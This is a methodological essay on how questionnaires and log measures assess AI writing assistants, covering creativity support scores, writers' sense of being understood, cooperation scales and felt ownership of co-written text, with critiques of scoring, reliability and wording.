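Cherry and Latulipe suggest reading scores like school grades, with an A above 90 and an F below 50, but they don't derive these cut-offs from data. They also give the bottom of the rating scale as 0 in one place and 1 in another. If ratings start at 1, the lowest possible score is 10 rather than 0, and a writer who gives middling ratings throughout scores 55 rather than 50.

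Only one of the twelve statements contains the word "creative". One enjoyment statement, about being happy to use the tool regularly, is close to a question about reuse, and one results statement is about satisfaction. Any correlation between the index and a separate rating of reuse or satisfaction is therefore partly due to this overlap.

Immersion suits a paintbrush better than a co-writer, because a tool scores higher on both statements when the user forgets about it. An assistant that raises a good objection to the plot may score lower because the writer notices it. An early version of the index had a statement about the tool "disappearing" during the activity. One participant wrote, "Yes, it disappeared, but it would have been easier if it stayed," taking the statement literally.

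To check whether scores are stable, Cherry and Latulipe had 12 people sketch with a simple drawing program and repeat the session three weeks later. The overall index correlated at 0.64 between sessions. Enjoyment was the most stable factor (0.81), while expressiveness (0.49), immersion (0.38) and collaboration (0.24) were less stable. The researchers call every factor but collaboration satisfactory, though immersion's correlation is low for that label. Participants chose what to sketch each time, so some of the change in scores may reflect a different experience. With 12 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.64 runs from about 0.1 to 0.89, which is too wide to establish how stable the index is.

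Answers to the paired statements do not always correlate strongly either. In three other studies, with 5, 11 and 16 people, Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.84 for expressiveness, but 0.47, 0.52 and 0.79 for exploration. The lower values for exploration are understandable, since a tool can suggest many ideas but give the writer no way to keep track of them.

### Collaboration with people and with machines

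Collaboration in the index means working with other people. From the start, participants who had worked alone did not know how to rate it, and many left the slider in the middle. Cherry and Latulipe eventually added a "not applicable" box, which counts as zero.

That zero doesn't affect the score if the writer never chooses collaboration as the more important of a pair, as in the example above. But each time a lone writer does choose it, the tool's highest possible score falls by 20 / 3, or about 6.7 points. After three such choices, the highest possible score is 80.

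This makes comparisons with older scores risky. In the only writing study in the original article, 16 crowd workers each wrote a story in Google Docs with a partner who was secretly working with the researchers. Google Docs scored 87.73, and collaboration supplied about a quarter of that. With the same weights and a zero for collaboration, the score would have been about 65. So if an AI assistant scores 70 when people write alone, a researcher can't conclude that it supports creativity less well than plain Google Docs did in 2014.

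The larger difficulty is that an AI co-writer does collaborate, in a sense, and the original Creativity Support Index doesn't measure how well. According to Cox and colleagues, the Mixed-Initiative Creativity Support Index adds a dimension for how much control people feel they have over a co-creative AI partner and how well they can communicate with it. Writers complain about these things. One of Mirowski and colleagues' participants, for example, could not add a character without upsetting the rest of the plot. The mixed-initiative version is still rarely used, appearing in only two of the 173 evaluations in Cox and colleagues' review.

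### Dropping weights and factors

Researchers often shorten the index because its fifteen comparisons are tedious and two of its statements, which are about other people, seem out of place in a study of solitary writing. The short-story writer's answers show how much these cuts can matter.

| How the researcher computes the score | Result |
|---|---|
| Full index | 71.7 |
| No weights, all six factors | 53.3 |
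| No weights, collaboration left out | 64.0 |
| Weights from the ten pairs without collaboration, divided by 2 | 75.5 |
| The same, but still divided by 3 | 50.3 |

Without weights, enjoyment counts as much as exploration, although this writer ranked it far lower. Five factors form only ten pairs, so the largest possible total is 200, and dividing by 2 gives a score out of 100. A researcher who kept the original divisor would report a score that is much too low.

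Cherry and Latulipe advise against all of these changes. They recommend that a study without the paired comparisons report scores for individual factors and no overall index. They also recommend that a study that leaves out a factor give the standard score as well and explain how it computed the modified one. *TreeWriter* left out the collaboration factor because its tasks were for single authors, but still computed an overall score by "the published procedure", which has no five-factor version.

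This advice is sound for comparing scores across studies. It matters less when the same people use two tools for the same task and the researcher treats both sets of answers alike. In that case, the factor scores are usually more useful than the total because they show where one tool is better. But dropping the weights can still change which tool has the higher total if one is better at something the writers consider unimportant.

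Rewording a questionnaire statement can change what it measures. *CRAFT* used some of the factors on a seven-point scale and replaced "system or tool" with "the new writing approach", which might include the glasses, the AI and the habit of writing while out and about. Its exploration statement also includes the phrase "without a lot of tedious, repetitive interaction". Cherry and Latulipe had that phrase in their early version and removed it after a participant in a drawing study objected, "I kind of like tedious, repetitive interaction". Someone who disagrees with the longer statement may have found it hard to explore ideas, or may have explored them happily but with a lot of repetitive work.

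### The index with writers in 2026

Yoshida and colleagues used the weighted index in their first experiment, with 11 engineers from a technology company. Each engineer wrote two short stories, spending 20 to 25 minutes on each. For one story, the tool offered help automatically after 20 seconds without typing, or when the writer pressed a button. For the other, writers had to type their requests into a chat. The test is modest because each engineer wrote so little, though having everyone use both versions gives more information than splitting 11 people into two groups would.

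Expressiveness was higher when the tool worked out what help to offer (p = 0.034 after correction for multiple tests), but the overall index did not differ significantly (adjusted p = 0.498).

For expressiveness, the rank-biserial correlation, which compares each writer's two ratings, was 0.92, where 1 would mean that every change favoured the same version. The common-language effect size was 0.67, which means that a randomly chosen rating of one version would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other about two-thirds of the time. So the writers differed a good deal in how they used the scale, but nearly all the changes between each writer's two ratings were in the same direction.

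The abstract also claims an improvement in "idea exploration", based on interviews in which participants praised the variety of suggestions. The index has a factor for exploration, but the researchers don't list it among the outcomes with large effects. The writers may have valued being handed ideas without thinking of it as exploring. The experiment also changed both who started the exchange and whether the writer had to compose a request, so it can't show which change made people feel more expressive. Because outside readers did not rate the stories, the result concerns support for creativity and doesn't establish how creative the text was.

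Mirowski and colleagues gave the index to 25 writers and performers, most of them professionals. In three-hour sessions, participants spent 90 minutes being introduced to Fabula and using it individually, then completed the survey and joined an hour-long group discussion. Scores were highest among self-described novices and people who had worked in film, and lowest among theatre makers. Experienced writers had mixed opinions on a separate set of questions about topics such as surprise, pride and the uniqueness of the text.

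The researchers infer that this way of working may suit casual writers and screenwriters best. That fits the comments, but the groups must have been small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and friends of those contacts. They also didn't compare the tool with another one. Cherry and Latulipe warn that a score reflects the tool, the task and the user's expertise together, so researchers should vary only one of these at a time. In this study, the theatre makers and the film people differed in both their training and what they were trying to write.

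The app itself may explain part of the gap. Two participants tried to generate a stage play and found that the app kept returning to screenplay format. The team has since added formatting for plays and replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with newer models, so the low theatre scores apply to an earlier version.

The weights are also uncertain because the paired comparisons, as Mirowski and colleagues print them, are about what is most important "when writing comedy material". Mirowski had earlier studied comedians who used language models, and the phrase may be left over from that work. If the participants saw this wording, a playwright working on a tragedy had to judge what matters when writing comedy, and those answers set the weight of each factor.

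## How do questionnaires ask whether the system understood the writer?

When the tenant with the broken boiler agrees that the AI understood what she was trying to say, she could mean at least four things:

- It followed her instruction. She asked for a firmer ending and got one.
- It inferred an aim she hadn't stated, such as getting the landlord to commit to a date.
- It matched her style, so the new sentences sounded like the ones she had typed.
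- It improved as they went on, and stopped offering the legal phrases she kept deleting.

A system can do well on one of these kinds of understanding and badly on another. For example, an ending that threatens court action is firmer, but it doesn't help a tenant who hopes to renew her lease. CoAuthor asked a single question about understanding and left writers to decide which kind it meant.

Whatever their wording, such items measure the writer's impression and can't establish whether a language model understands anything. The tenant sees only the suggestions, and she may feel understood simply because thousands of other tenants have written much the same letter.

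### Intent, style and improvement over time

Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, wrote separate items for three of the four meanings:

- "The suggestion matched what I was trying to express at that moment."
- "The assistant understood my writing style and preferences."
- "The assistant became more aligned with my intent as the interaction progressed."

Thirty people, most of whom had or were pursuing a doctorate, wrote with four versions of an assistant built on GPT-5.1 and filled in the questionnaire after each. One version responded only to explicit requests. Another offered continuations unprompted, based on the text so far. A third also used the writer's history of accepting, changing or rejecting suggestions. The fourth, adaptive version ignored this history early in a document and used it later, when it also offered suggestions after shorter pauses.

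Fang and colleagues published how many people chose each rating from 1 to 7, which gives these averages:

| | On request | Unprompted | Unprompted, with history | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched what I was trying to express | 3.13 | 4.70 | 4.90 | 5.10 |
| Understood my style | 3.30 | 3.67 | 4.80 | 5.10 |
| Became more aligned | 3.27 | 4.13 | 5.10 | 5.00 |
| I felt in control of the assistant | 3.13 | 3.77 | 4.63 | 5.20 |
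| Suggestions accepted (from logs) | – | 18.55% | 21.62% | 27.87% |

The two middle columns give the best evidence for using separate items. Adding the history raised the intent rating by only 0.20 points, but it raised the style rating by 1.13 and the rating for improvement by 0.97. This is plausible because the existing text already shows what the next sentence should be about, while a record of rejected suggestions also shows what the writer dislikes. A single question about understanding would have hidden this difference. However, the study is small, and the researchers report no significance tests for the ratings.

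Writers' impressions of improvement can also differ from how the system works. On the improvement item, 13 of the 30 writers gave a favourable rating, 5 or higher, to the unprompted version without history, which could not learn from their choices. Its suggestions may still have improved, because a longer text gives a model more context. When Fang and colleagues simulated writing sessions, acceptance rose towards the end of documents even without history. The writers may also have adapted to the assistant.

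### Rating a statement "very good"

The questionnaire presents statements but asks people to rate them from "very bad" to "very good". For the item about matching what the writer was trying to express, most people could probably work out that "very good" meant a very good match. The item about improvement is harder to interpret, because someone whose assistant was excellent throughout should disagree that it became more aligned, but might well rate its alignment "very good".

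The scale fits the workload questions worst. When rating how mentally demanding the task was, a writer could choose "very good" to mean that it was pleasantly easy or that it was a good challenge. Someone in a hurry might ignore the labels and choose 7 to mean "a lot", because higher numbers usually mean more workload on workload questionnaires.

Fang and colleagues treat high numbers as favourable, so they interpret this item's higher average for the adaptive version (4.97, against 3.00 for the on-request version) as a lower workload. If participants used high numbers to mean high workload, they found the adaptive version the most demanding. The logs support the researchers' interpretation, since editing took an average of 46 minutes with the on-request version and 31 with the adaptive one, but a shorter task can still be tiring. An agreement scale for the statements and a scale from "very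 low" to "very high" for workload would have avoided the problem.

### Understanding and autonomy

A writer who feels understood may also feel in charge, and questionnaires sometimes put items about both in the same scale. *AI Personalization Paradox* includes "The writing outcome aligned with my intention and plan" in its autonomy scale, along with items on having full control and on the AI being the assistant. Its alignment scale includes "Overall, I believe AI understands my intentions well".

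The two statements differ in principle. A writer who rejects every suggestion and writes the essay herself can end up with what she planned even if the system never understood the plan. But the difference shrinks as the AI supplies more of the text. In this study, unchanged AI text made up 71% of the average essay in one group and 92% in the other, so judging the outcome largely meant judging the AI's output.

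To find out whether understanding and autonomy are separate, a researcher could start by giving the same writers several items on each and correlating the two scores. Because unreliable scales make a correlation look weaker than it is, the usual correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(α₁ × α₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the scales' Cronbach's alphas. The alphas in *AI Personalization Paradox* are 0.819 for autonomy and 0.939 for alignment, so the divisor is 0.877. An observed correlation of 0.60 would become 0.68, which leaves room for two constructs. An observed 0.85 would become 0.97, and the scales would be measuring practically the same thing. The item about the outcome should come out of the autonomy scale first (and the alpha be recalculated), or the overlap in wording will inflate the result.

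Confirmatory factor analysis is a stricter test. The researcher specifies which items reflect which factor, then checks how closely that model reproduces the correlations among the items. If a model with separate factors for understanding and autonomy fits no better than a model with a single factor, there is little reason to report two scores. The analysis usually requires at least 100 people, more than twice the 46 in that study.

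An experiment could go further by separately varying the information the system receives and the control the writer has. Half the writers would use a system that had been given the purpose of their letter, and half would use one that had not. Within each half, suggestions would either require the writer's approval or go straight into the text. If understanding and autonomy are separate constructs, giving the system the purpose should mainly affect ratings of understanding, and requiring approval should mainly affect ratings of autonomy. Some spillover is likely even then, because having to correct a system that produces unsuitable text actually reduces the writer's control.

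The *MindCopilot* ratings suggest that the spillover can be large. Writers' sense of control rose by 0.87 points when the history was added, although it gave them no new way to control the assistant. The version that acted only on request had the lowest rating for control over when and how the assistant intervened. This is hard to explain unless people were partly rating how much they liked that version.

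### Questionnaires about a dialogue partner

Researchers who study conversation have a related concept, the partner model, which is a person's beliefs about how well the other party can communicate. People first base these beliefs on stereotypes and past experience, then revise them during the conversation. Someone who expects a machine to take everything literally will phrase requests differently from someone who expects it to infer what they leave unsaid.

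Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023), in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, developed a measure of these beliefs for speech interfaces such as Siri and Alexa. They had 21 people put the same questions to both assistants and to a human researcher, then suggest pairs of opposite words to describe how the three differed. After adding material from existing questionnaires, they reduced the pool to 51 pairs, then to 23 and finally 18, using answers from several hundred people. Respondents place the system on a seven-point scale between the two words of each pair. The pairs form three factors:

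| Factor | Pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and dependability | 9 | Competent–incompetent, precise–vague, cooperative–uncooperative |
| Human-likeness | 6 | Warm–cold, personal–generic, social–transactional |
| Communicative flexibility | 3 | Flexible–inflexible, interpretive–literal, spontaneous–predetermined |

None of the pairs mentions understanding. The closest is interpretive–literal, which puts two of the tenant's possible meanings at opposite ends. A literal system does exactly what she asks, while an interpretive one works out what she is trying to achieve. A writer could reasonably want a literal system for fixing commas and an interpretive one for finding an argument.

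The interpretive–literal pair belongs to the weakest factor, flexibility. In a study of 117 people, when the factor still had four pairs, its Cronbach's alpha was only 0.54, which implies an average correlation of about 0.23 between them. Interpretive–literal also had the lowest score of all 23 pairs on a standard check of whether items share enough variance to be analysed together. Perhaps respondents had little basis for their ratings, since the voice assistants of the time rarely interpreted anything. The factor might be more reliable for current writing assistants, but that would need to be tested.

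The instructions also asked people about the speech interfaces they used most, not about a particular conversation. Researchers studying co-writing could give the questionnaire before and after a session to see whether the session changed the writer's beliefs.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, offer a measure that does concern a single piece of joint work. Their Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements, rated from 1 to 6, that begin "I had the feeling that". Three of them bear on understanding:

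- "the agent knew enough of my goals to collaborate with me"
- "the agent was able to incorporate information I shared"
- "the agent was able to react to external guidance"

Other statements are about whether the agent was dependable, predictable and informative. There is nothing about style.

Attig and colleagues tested the scale with 94 students who played a cooperative card game, 182 people who checked facts in encyclopedia articles with a chatbot, and 133 electric-car drivers who used a trip planner. Unlike the partner-model pairs, the statements form a single factor. Alpha was at least 0.90 in every sample, and the score's correlation with ratings of the partner's competence ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A high score therefore shows that someone found the agent a good partner in general, but it is weak evidence that the agent seemed to know that person's goals. Attig and colleagues suggest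 using individual statements to find out what an agent lacks. This is reasonable when the same people compare two systems, but the answers are so closely related that small differences between statements may mean little.

They also dropped a fifteenth statement, that the agent could realise "that we had different approaches to achieving the goal". It fitted poorly with the others, and the card players were less confident about answering it than any other statement. I think this is a pity, because noticing a difference in approach is a large part of understanding a co-writer, though people can rarely observe whether an agent has noticed one.

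The same researchers' Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements in three groups, about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), the respondent ("I supported the agent") and the partner ("The agent supported me"). A three-factor model fitted better than a single-factor model in all seven samples. In the card game, average ratings of the partner fell from 4.4 for a human to 3.9 for a program based on human play and 2.4 for a program that taught itself a less readable style. Players' ratings of their own contribution barely changed (4.5, 4.7 and 4.6). The researchers suspect that people see themselves as cooperative whatever the partner does. Players also learned whether the partner was human before they filled in the scales, which may have raised the human partner's ratings.

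Neither scale has been tested on people writing a text together with an AI. The fact-checking task comes closest. In that task, the one-factor model of cooperativity fitted poorly for one of the four chatbot versions, the one that added sources without being asked.

### Acceptance and editing as stand-ins

Logs seem to avoid these problems of wording. If a suggestion matches what the writer meant, she should accept it and leave it unchanged. Two common log measures are based on this idea. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that writers accept. Edit distance, in its simplest form, is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the suggestion into the final text.

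Acceptance and ratings do rise together across the three unprompted versions in *MindCopilot*. But writers rejected 72% of the adaptive version's suggestions and still gave it 5.10 out of 7 for matching what they were trying to express. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, the group with personalised suggestions accepted 49% of them and the other group 31%, but ratings of alignment did not differ significantly. The published test statistics even put the group that accepted less slightly ahead. (They are consistent with each other only if 39 of the 46 writers answered the alignment items.)

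Writers can accept a suggestion that missed their intent for several reasons. They may not notice the difference, as in Fang and colleagues' example of a writer who means to say that some studies suggest an effect and gets a fluent sentence that states the effect as fact. They may be too rushed to care. They may want one good phrase and intend to rewrite the rest. Or the suggestion may change their minds, so that they prefer it to what they meant even though the system did not understand them.

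A writer can also reject a suggestion that matched what she meant to write. She may have been about to type the same thing and want the words to be her own. The suggestion may arrive while she is fixing an earlier line, or repeat something she has just written. Sometimes reading the suggestion confirms where the paragraph is going, and she can carry on without accepting it.

Fang and colleagues tried to improve on both measures. Their Hierarchical Acceptance Rate is the share of suggestions that pass a checklist, which a language model applies in order. The checklist starts with basic faults, such as repeating the writer's last words, then covers format and style, and ends with topic, key facts and intent. The model compares each suggestion with what the writer of an existing article wrote next, so a good sentence that takes the argument in a different direction fails. With GPT-5.1 as the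 judge, the checklist results matched experts' decisions in 81.1% of cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.154. If both figures describe the same comparison, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 78%.

Knowledge-aware Editing Distance gives more weight to edits that take more thought. Correcting a temperature from 273 K to 298 K changes only two characters, but the writer has to know that the figure is wrong and find the right one. In CoAuthor's logs, this measure correlated at 0.69 with the time writers spent editing a suggestion, compared with 0.59 for a character count. It is therefore a better estimate of effort, but not necessarily of misunderstanding. A writer may spend five minutes polishing a sentence that already expressed what she meant, or accept one without reading it closely enough to notice that it didn't.

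A more direct method would be to interrupt writers after a small sample of their decisions, including rejections, and ask whether the suggestion matched what they meant. The answers would show how often writers using a given tool accept suggestions that miss their meaning or reject ones that match it, though the interruptions would annoy them somewhat.

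## What is felt ownership, and which questions capture it?

A text can match what the writer meant and still not feel like theirs. Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks set out the theory of psychological ownership in two articles, in 2001 and 2003. They defined it as the feeling that a thing, or a piece of it, is one's own. They began with employees, who may come to feel that a project or even a whole company is theirs although someone else legally owns it.

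The words "a piece of it" matter for co-writing because writers may feel that some parts of the work, such as the ideas, are more theirs than others. One participant in the study by Yoshida and colleagues liked the tool's help with phrasing but felt that "my territory was invaded" when it offered ideas for themes. However, questionnaires nearly always have people rate the text as a whole.

Pierce and colleagues proposed three routes to ownership:

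- **Control.** People come to feel that a thing is theirs when they can decide what happens to it.
- **Intimate knowledge.** Long familiarity has the same effect, as with a tenant who has looked after a rented garden for years.
- **Investment of the self.** People put time, effort, ideas and values into a thing, most obviously when they create it.

Someone who writes alone usually takes all three routes at once, but someone who writes with a language model can take some without the others. A consultant who sends a report back to the model for five rounds of changes has plenty of control over it, but if she only skims the final version, she may not know everything in it.

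Questionnaires often cover control and effort, but none of the instruments compared below has an item on how well the writer knows the text. Such an item could be "I could explain why each paragraph is there without rereading it". As agents write whole documents, intimate knowledge of the text may be the first route to ownership that writers lose.

### Ownership and its neighbours

People can legally own a work without feeling that it is theirs. Polimetla, Gero and Glassman, in *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership*, interviewed 21 creative professionals about one project that felt strongly like their own and one that did not. One participant, a painter and glass artist, kept the copyright in commissioned pieces but chose them as the project that did not feel like their own, because they weren't the kind of work the artist would otherwise make.

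People can also write something without feeling that they own it. A filmmaker who had ghostwritten scenes for someone else's film felt "not even a little bit of ownership", having no say in how the scenes were shot or edited.

Responsibility depends partly on a person's role. A press officer is responsible for a statement that the legal department wrote, whether or not she feels that it is hers. Agency, meaning control over the writing, is one of Pierce and colleagues' routes to ownership, so it may cause the feeling of ownership but is distinct from it.

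Pride is harder to separate from ownership. A nonfiction writer told Polimetla and colleagues that being proud of a work had little to do with owning it, "at least not directly". A musician described a "creative attachment" to a piece without feeling any ownership of it, which is a problem for any questionnaire that counts emotional attachment as ownership. Polimetla and colleagues therefore leave pride and enjoyment out of their definition, but acknowledge that others might define ownership differently.

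### Seven ways to measure it

The simplest measure is a single statement that the text is "mine", as in CoAuthor. Although this statement is vague, it comes closest to Pierce and colleagues' definition.

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, averaged answers to four items on personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. Their score counts responsibility as part of ownership, although they also cite Pierce and colleagues for the idea that a sense of responsibility results from ownership. If an employer makes someone responsible for a text, that person's score may rise even though the text feels no more like theirs.

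The three-item ownership scale in *AI Personalization Paradox* (author, main contributor, totally accountable) is reliable, but it has no item on attachment, and two of its items can be read as factual statements about who did the work and who will take the blame. The questionnaire also has a separate scale for the credit writers give themselves, including the item "Overall, I contribute to the writing". This is similar to the item about being the main contributor, so the ownership and credit scores are bound to overlap.

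Another set of items comes from medical publishing. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has criteria for who deserves a place in a paper's list of authors: a substantial contribution, drafting or critical revision, final approval, and accountability for the work. Draxler and colleagues turned criteria of this kind into statements about AI-assisted postcards, and *Supporting Without Taking Over* adapted five of the statements:

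- being the main contributor to the content
- having made substantial contributions to it
- having drafted the text
- having given final approval
- feeling like the author

The journal editors require an author to meet every criterion, but averaging the answers lets strong agreement about final approval make up for having drafted nothing, and anyone who presses "submit" has arguably given final approval.

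Draxler and colleagues' original set also included "My name should appear underneath this postcard," which is a claim to declared authorship. A researcher who includes it in an ownership score cannot cleanly compare how much people feel they own a text with whose name they put on it.

The two 2026 studies also classify accountability differently. *AI Personalization Paradox* counts being "totally accountable" towards ownership, while *Supporting Without Taking Over* counts being "completely responsible" towards control. A writer who feels answerable for a text but had little say in it would score higher on ownership in the first study and on control in the second.

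Draxler and colleagues also devised a slider from "Me" to "AI" for the question "To whom should this text belong?" The word "should" invites a judgement about fairness or law. Someone who thinks that software can't own anything might move the slider all the way to "Me" for a text they barely read. The slider also has no option for a third party, such as the employer who commissioned the text.

Amar and colleagues had writers compare two finished documents and say which they would be "more comfortable publishing under your own name as-is". A writer who would be embarrassed to publish either document can still choose one. The words "as-is" also make the answer depend on quality and accuracy, since a careful scientist may refuse to publish a draft she wrote entirely herself until someone has checked the figures.

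Finally, Yoshida and colleagues have an item labelled "Ownership" that appears to concern whether the tool let people create from their own intentions and ideas. The item is mainly a judgement of the tool. It resembles the item on intention and plan that *AI Personalization Paradox* lists under autonomy.

| Instrument | What a high score suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "This is mine" | The text as a whole feels like the writer's own | Whether that is because of the ideas, the wording or the effort |
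| Ownership, responsibility and two kinds of connection | The writer is attached to the text and would answer for it | How much of it they produced, and whether they are attached to the text or to its subject |
| Author, main contributor, accountable | The writer sees themselves as the main source of the text | Whether they care about it |
| Five authorship criteria | The writer did things that would normally earn a byline | Whether the result feels like theirs |
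| "To whom should this text belong?" | The writer has a better claim than the AI | Whether that claim is strong |
| Publishing under one's own name | The text is good enough and safe enough to sign | Whether the writer made it or feels close to it |
| Creating from one's own intentions and ideas | The tool left room for the writer's plans | Whether the writer recognises the result as their own |

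These differences can affect a study's conclusions. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, 401 people wrote about gratitude with an AI that either suggested wording or offered only questions to think about. Those who got questions placed the ownership slider nearer to "Me", but the two groups' scores on the five-item scale did not differ significantly. The kind of help explained about 2% of the variance in slider ratings and 0.2% in scale scores, after allowing for the study's other factors.

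A significant result on one measure and a nonsignificant result on another do not prove that the measures respond differently. Only a direct comparison could show that. But a difference would be easy to explain, because writers who must weigh their own ownership against the AI's have little reason to credit an AI that contributed no wording. On the scale, writers who accepted a few suggested phrases can still agree fully that they drafted and approved the letter.

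### A framework with nine parts

Polimetla and colleagues criticize studies of AI-assisted creative work for either leaving participants to define ownership or confusing it with something else. Their framework has three dimensions: Person (how the work relates to the creator's self), Process (how the creator made it), and System (the materials, people and tools involved). Each dimension has three subdimensions, with one question for each.

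They also sorted the concepts in ten earlier papers under these headings. The last column shows how many of those papers they matched to each subdimension.

| Dimension | Subdimension | What the creator rates | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Embodiment | How far the work embodies their values, personality and identity | 5 |
| Person | Occupancy | How often they are preoccupied with it | 0 |
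| Person | Recognition | Whether they receive a lot of outside recognition | 0 |
| Process | Control | How much control they had over creative decisions | 3 |
| Process | Intentionality | How intentional those decisions were | 1 |
| Process | Effort | How much physical or mental effort they put in | 2 |
| System | Production | How closely they worked with the product physically | 0 |
| System | Abstraction | How closely they worked with it conceptually | 6 |
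| System | Interdependence | How independent they were | 6 |

The name of the last subdimension is confusing, because a high rating for interdependence means that the person worked independently. Production also fits writing poorly. The musician and the nonfiction writer both had trouble applying the idea of physical work to what they do. For a writer with an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent is probably wording the sentences.

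The mapping shows how little the earlier studies have in common, but some of the matches are questionable. Polimetla and colleagues put the "To whom should the text belong?" slider under interdependence, although a person can work closely with others and still believe that the result should belong to them. They put Joshi and Vogel's items on personal ownership and connection under embodiment. Their table omits the responsibility item, which has no obvious place in the framework.

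The three empty rows could mean that earlier researchers overlooked something. They could also mean that being preoccupied with a text, or receiving praise for it, isn't part of owning it.

None of the nine questions is about whether the work feels like the creator's own. Control and effort correspond to Pierce and colleagues' routes to ownership, and most of the other questions also describe the circumstances in which someone made the work or what happened afterwards. A high total therefore shows that conditions were favourable for ownership, but not whether the person felt it.

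### Does the evidence support nine parts?

The 21 professionals, including a ceramicist and a video game developer, chose their two projects before the interview. They first explained in their own words why one project felt more like theirs than the other, then used a web tool to rate both on the nine questions. Between a quarter and a third of the comments in these explanations were about control, while only three people mentioned recognition and one mentioned intentionality.

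Ratings were higher for the high-ownership project on all nine, and Polimetla and colleagues conclude that the framework "reliably distinguishes between ownership conditions". This result is unsurprising, because the participants had picked the projects for their contrast and had just spent part of an interview explaining it. The projects also often differed in many ways at once. For example, a YouTuber compared videos for a personal channel with videos made for a university job, and an architect compared an academic project with a professional one. Nine rewordings of "Did you care about this project?" would probably also have received higher ratings for the high-ownership project.

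To show that the parts are distinct, researchers need people whose ratings of them differ, such as someone who had a lot of control but made little effort. Group averages don't show these differences. Amar and colleagues asked writers three questions about how well they had expressed themselves in the document. The average preference for the agent was exactly the same on all three, but their alpha was only 0.55. That implies an average correlation of about 0.29, so individual writers often answered the three questions differently.

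In interviews, most of the professionals said that effort made little difference to their sense of ownership, and most said the same about how often they thought about a project. Yet they rated both higher for the project that felt like theirs. Effort and frequent thought can evidently accompany ownership without being part of it. As one reason, the nonfiction writer suggested that people think more about works they have had a chance to discuss with others.

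Ratings of the low-ownership projects varied more than ratings of the high-ownership ones. Polimetla and colleagues take this as a sign that people can lose ownership in different ways, and the interviews partly support this. One person had done a tiny share of a team's work, and another had written a great deal but had no say in how it was used. However, the high-ownership ratings were clustered near the top of the scale, so they had little room to vary.

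The claim that the framework covers everything is also hard to test, because headings as broad as intentionality and effort could fit almost any suggestion. When participants suggested missing topics, such as how closely the result matched the original plan or how difficult the work was, Polimetla and colleagues placed them under these two headings.

A better test would have a few hundred people each rate several texts, including some that they planned and a model worded, and some that a model planned and they worded. They would answer the nine questions and a plain item on whether the text feels like theirs. Factor analysis could then show whether the nine questions measure nine separate factors, three, or only one, and comparison with the plain item would show which of these are related to the feeling of ownership. The test would also cover writing with AI, which none of the 42 project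 descriptions mention.

### One speech on three instruments

Suppose a head teacher has to speak at a colleague's retirement party. She chooses three stories, decides on their order, thinks of a closing joke and gives a model a page of notes. The model writes 700 words, and she changes 35 of them, or 5%. Her answers might look like this, using a scale from 1 to 7 throughout:

| Instrument | Ratings | Average |
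|---|---|---|
| Four items on ownership, responsibility and connection | Personal ownership 5, responsibility 7, personal connection 7, emotional connection 7 | 6.5 |
| Five authorship criteria | Main contributor 6, substantial contributions 7, drafted it 1, final approval 7, author 3 | 4.8 |
| Nine-part framework | Embodiment 6, occupancy 5, recognition 4, control 6, intentionality 7, effort 3, production 1, abstraction 7, independence 2 | 4.6 |

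The writer would score high for ownership on the first instrument, even though a model worded almost all of the speech, and in the middle on the other two. Her answers are consistent, but the instruments give different weight to planning, wording and attachment.

Some of the 6.5 may reflect her feelings for her colleague rather than for the speech. She has known him for twenty years and would feel an emotional connection to almost any speech about him. Studies that use personal topics will tend to get higher scores on items about emotional connection than studies that use topics like school uniforms, even if the AI's role is identical.

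Her average of 4.8 depends on what she takes "content" to mean. She rated herself highly as a contributor because she was thinking of the stories. If she had been thinking of the sentences, she might have given herself a 2 for being the main contributor and a 3 for making substantial contributions, and her average would have fallen to 3.2.

Several participants in Yoshida and colleagues' study felt that the text was theirs for reasons other than having drafted it. One left most of the tool's text as it was but said "I can still tell it's my work", because they had accepted, chosen and corrected it. Another said they had the final say on the ideas. A questionnaire that asks mainly about drafting would miss both reasons.

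### Should there be one total?

The head teacher's nine ratings add up to 41. Suppose her deputy writes a speech about the new timetable from her outline, typing every word himself. He rates embodiment 3, occupancy 5, recognition 2, control 4, intentionality 5, effort 7, production 7, abstraction 3 and independence 5. His total is also 41. A designer could not tell from these totals that the two writers may need different changes to strengthen their sense of ownership. The deputy would need more say over the content, whereas the head teacher might need to write more of the sentences herself.

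Reza and colleagues give a more basic reason to keep the parts separate. They interviewed 15 writers and analysed the interviews using Linda Flower and John Hayes's model of writing. In this model, writers move back and forth between planning, translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing, while monitoring their progress. Writers who care most about content, such as academics, wanted to keep ownership of the planning. Those who care most about form, such as creative writers, wanted control over translating and reviewing.

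Averaging ownership ratings gives each aspect of the writing the same weight for every writer. If an academic and a poet both rate their ownership of the ideas at 7 and of the wording at 2, both score 4.5, even though the academic may be content with that and the poet may care most about the wording. Reza and colleagues also separate delegation (choosing which tasks to give the AI) from agency and ownership, so combining the three into one score would hide the relationships they want to study.

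Polimetla and colleagues likewise recommend reporting a profile rather than a single score, although their web tool also produces an overall number for each project.

Joshi and Vogel's data support combining their four items into a total. Alpha was 0.96 in one experiment and 0.92 in another, which implies average correlations of about 0.86 and 0.74. People who felt connected to a story nearly always felt responsible for it too. When answers are that similar, reporting four separate results adds little to reporting one, and an average is more precise because random errors in the individual answers partly cancel out. At the lower correlation, a single item would have an estimated reliability of 0.74, compared with 0.92 for all four together.

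The design of the experiments may have raised these figures. In the first, the conditions ranged from a three-word prompt to writing the whole story unaided. If Joshi and Vogel calculated alpha across all the stories together, any items that responded to this large contrast would correlate strongly. Based on their published averages and standard deviations, differences between conditions account for roughly 54% of the variance in the composite score. In the second experiment, where the prompts were all long, they account for only about 15%, and alpha was still 0.92. So the contrast explains at most some of the agreement between items.

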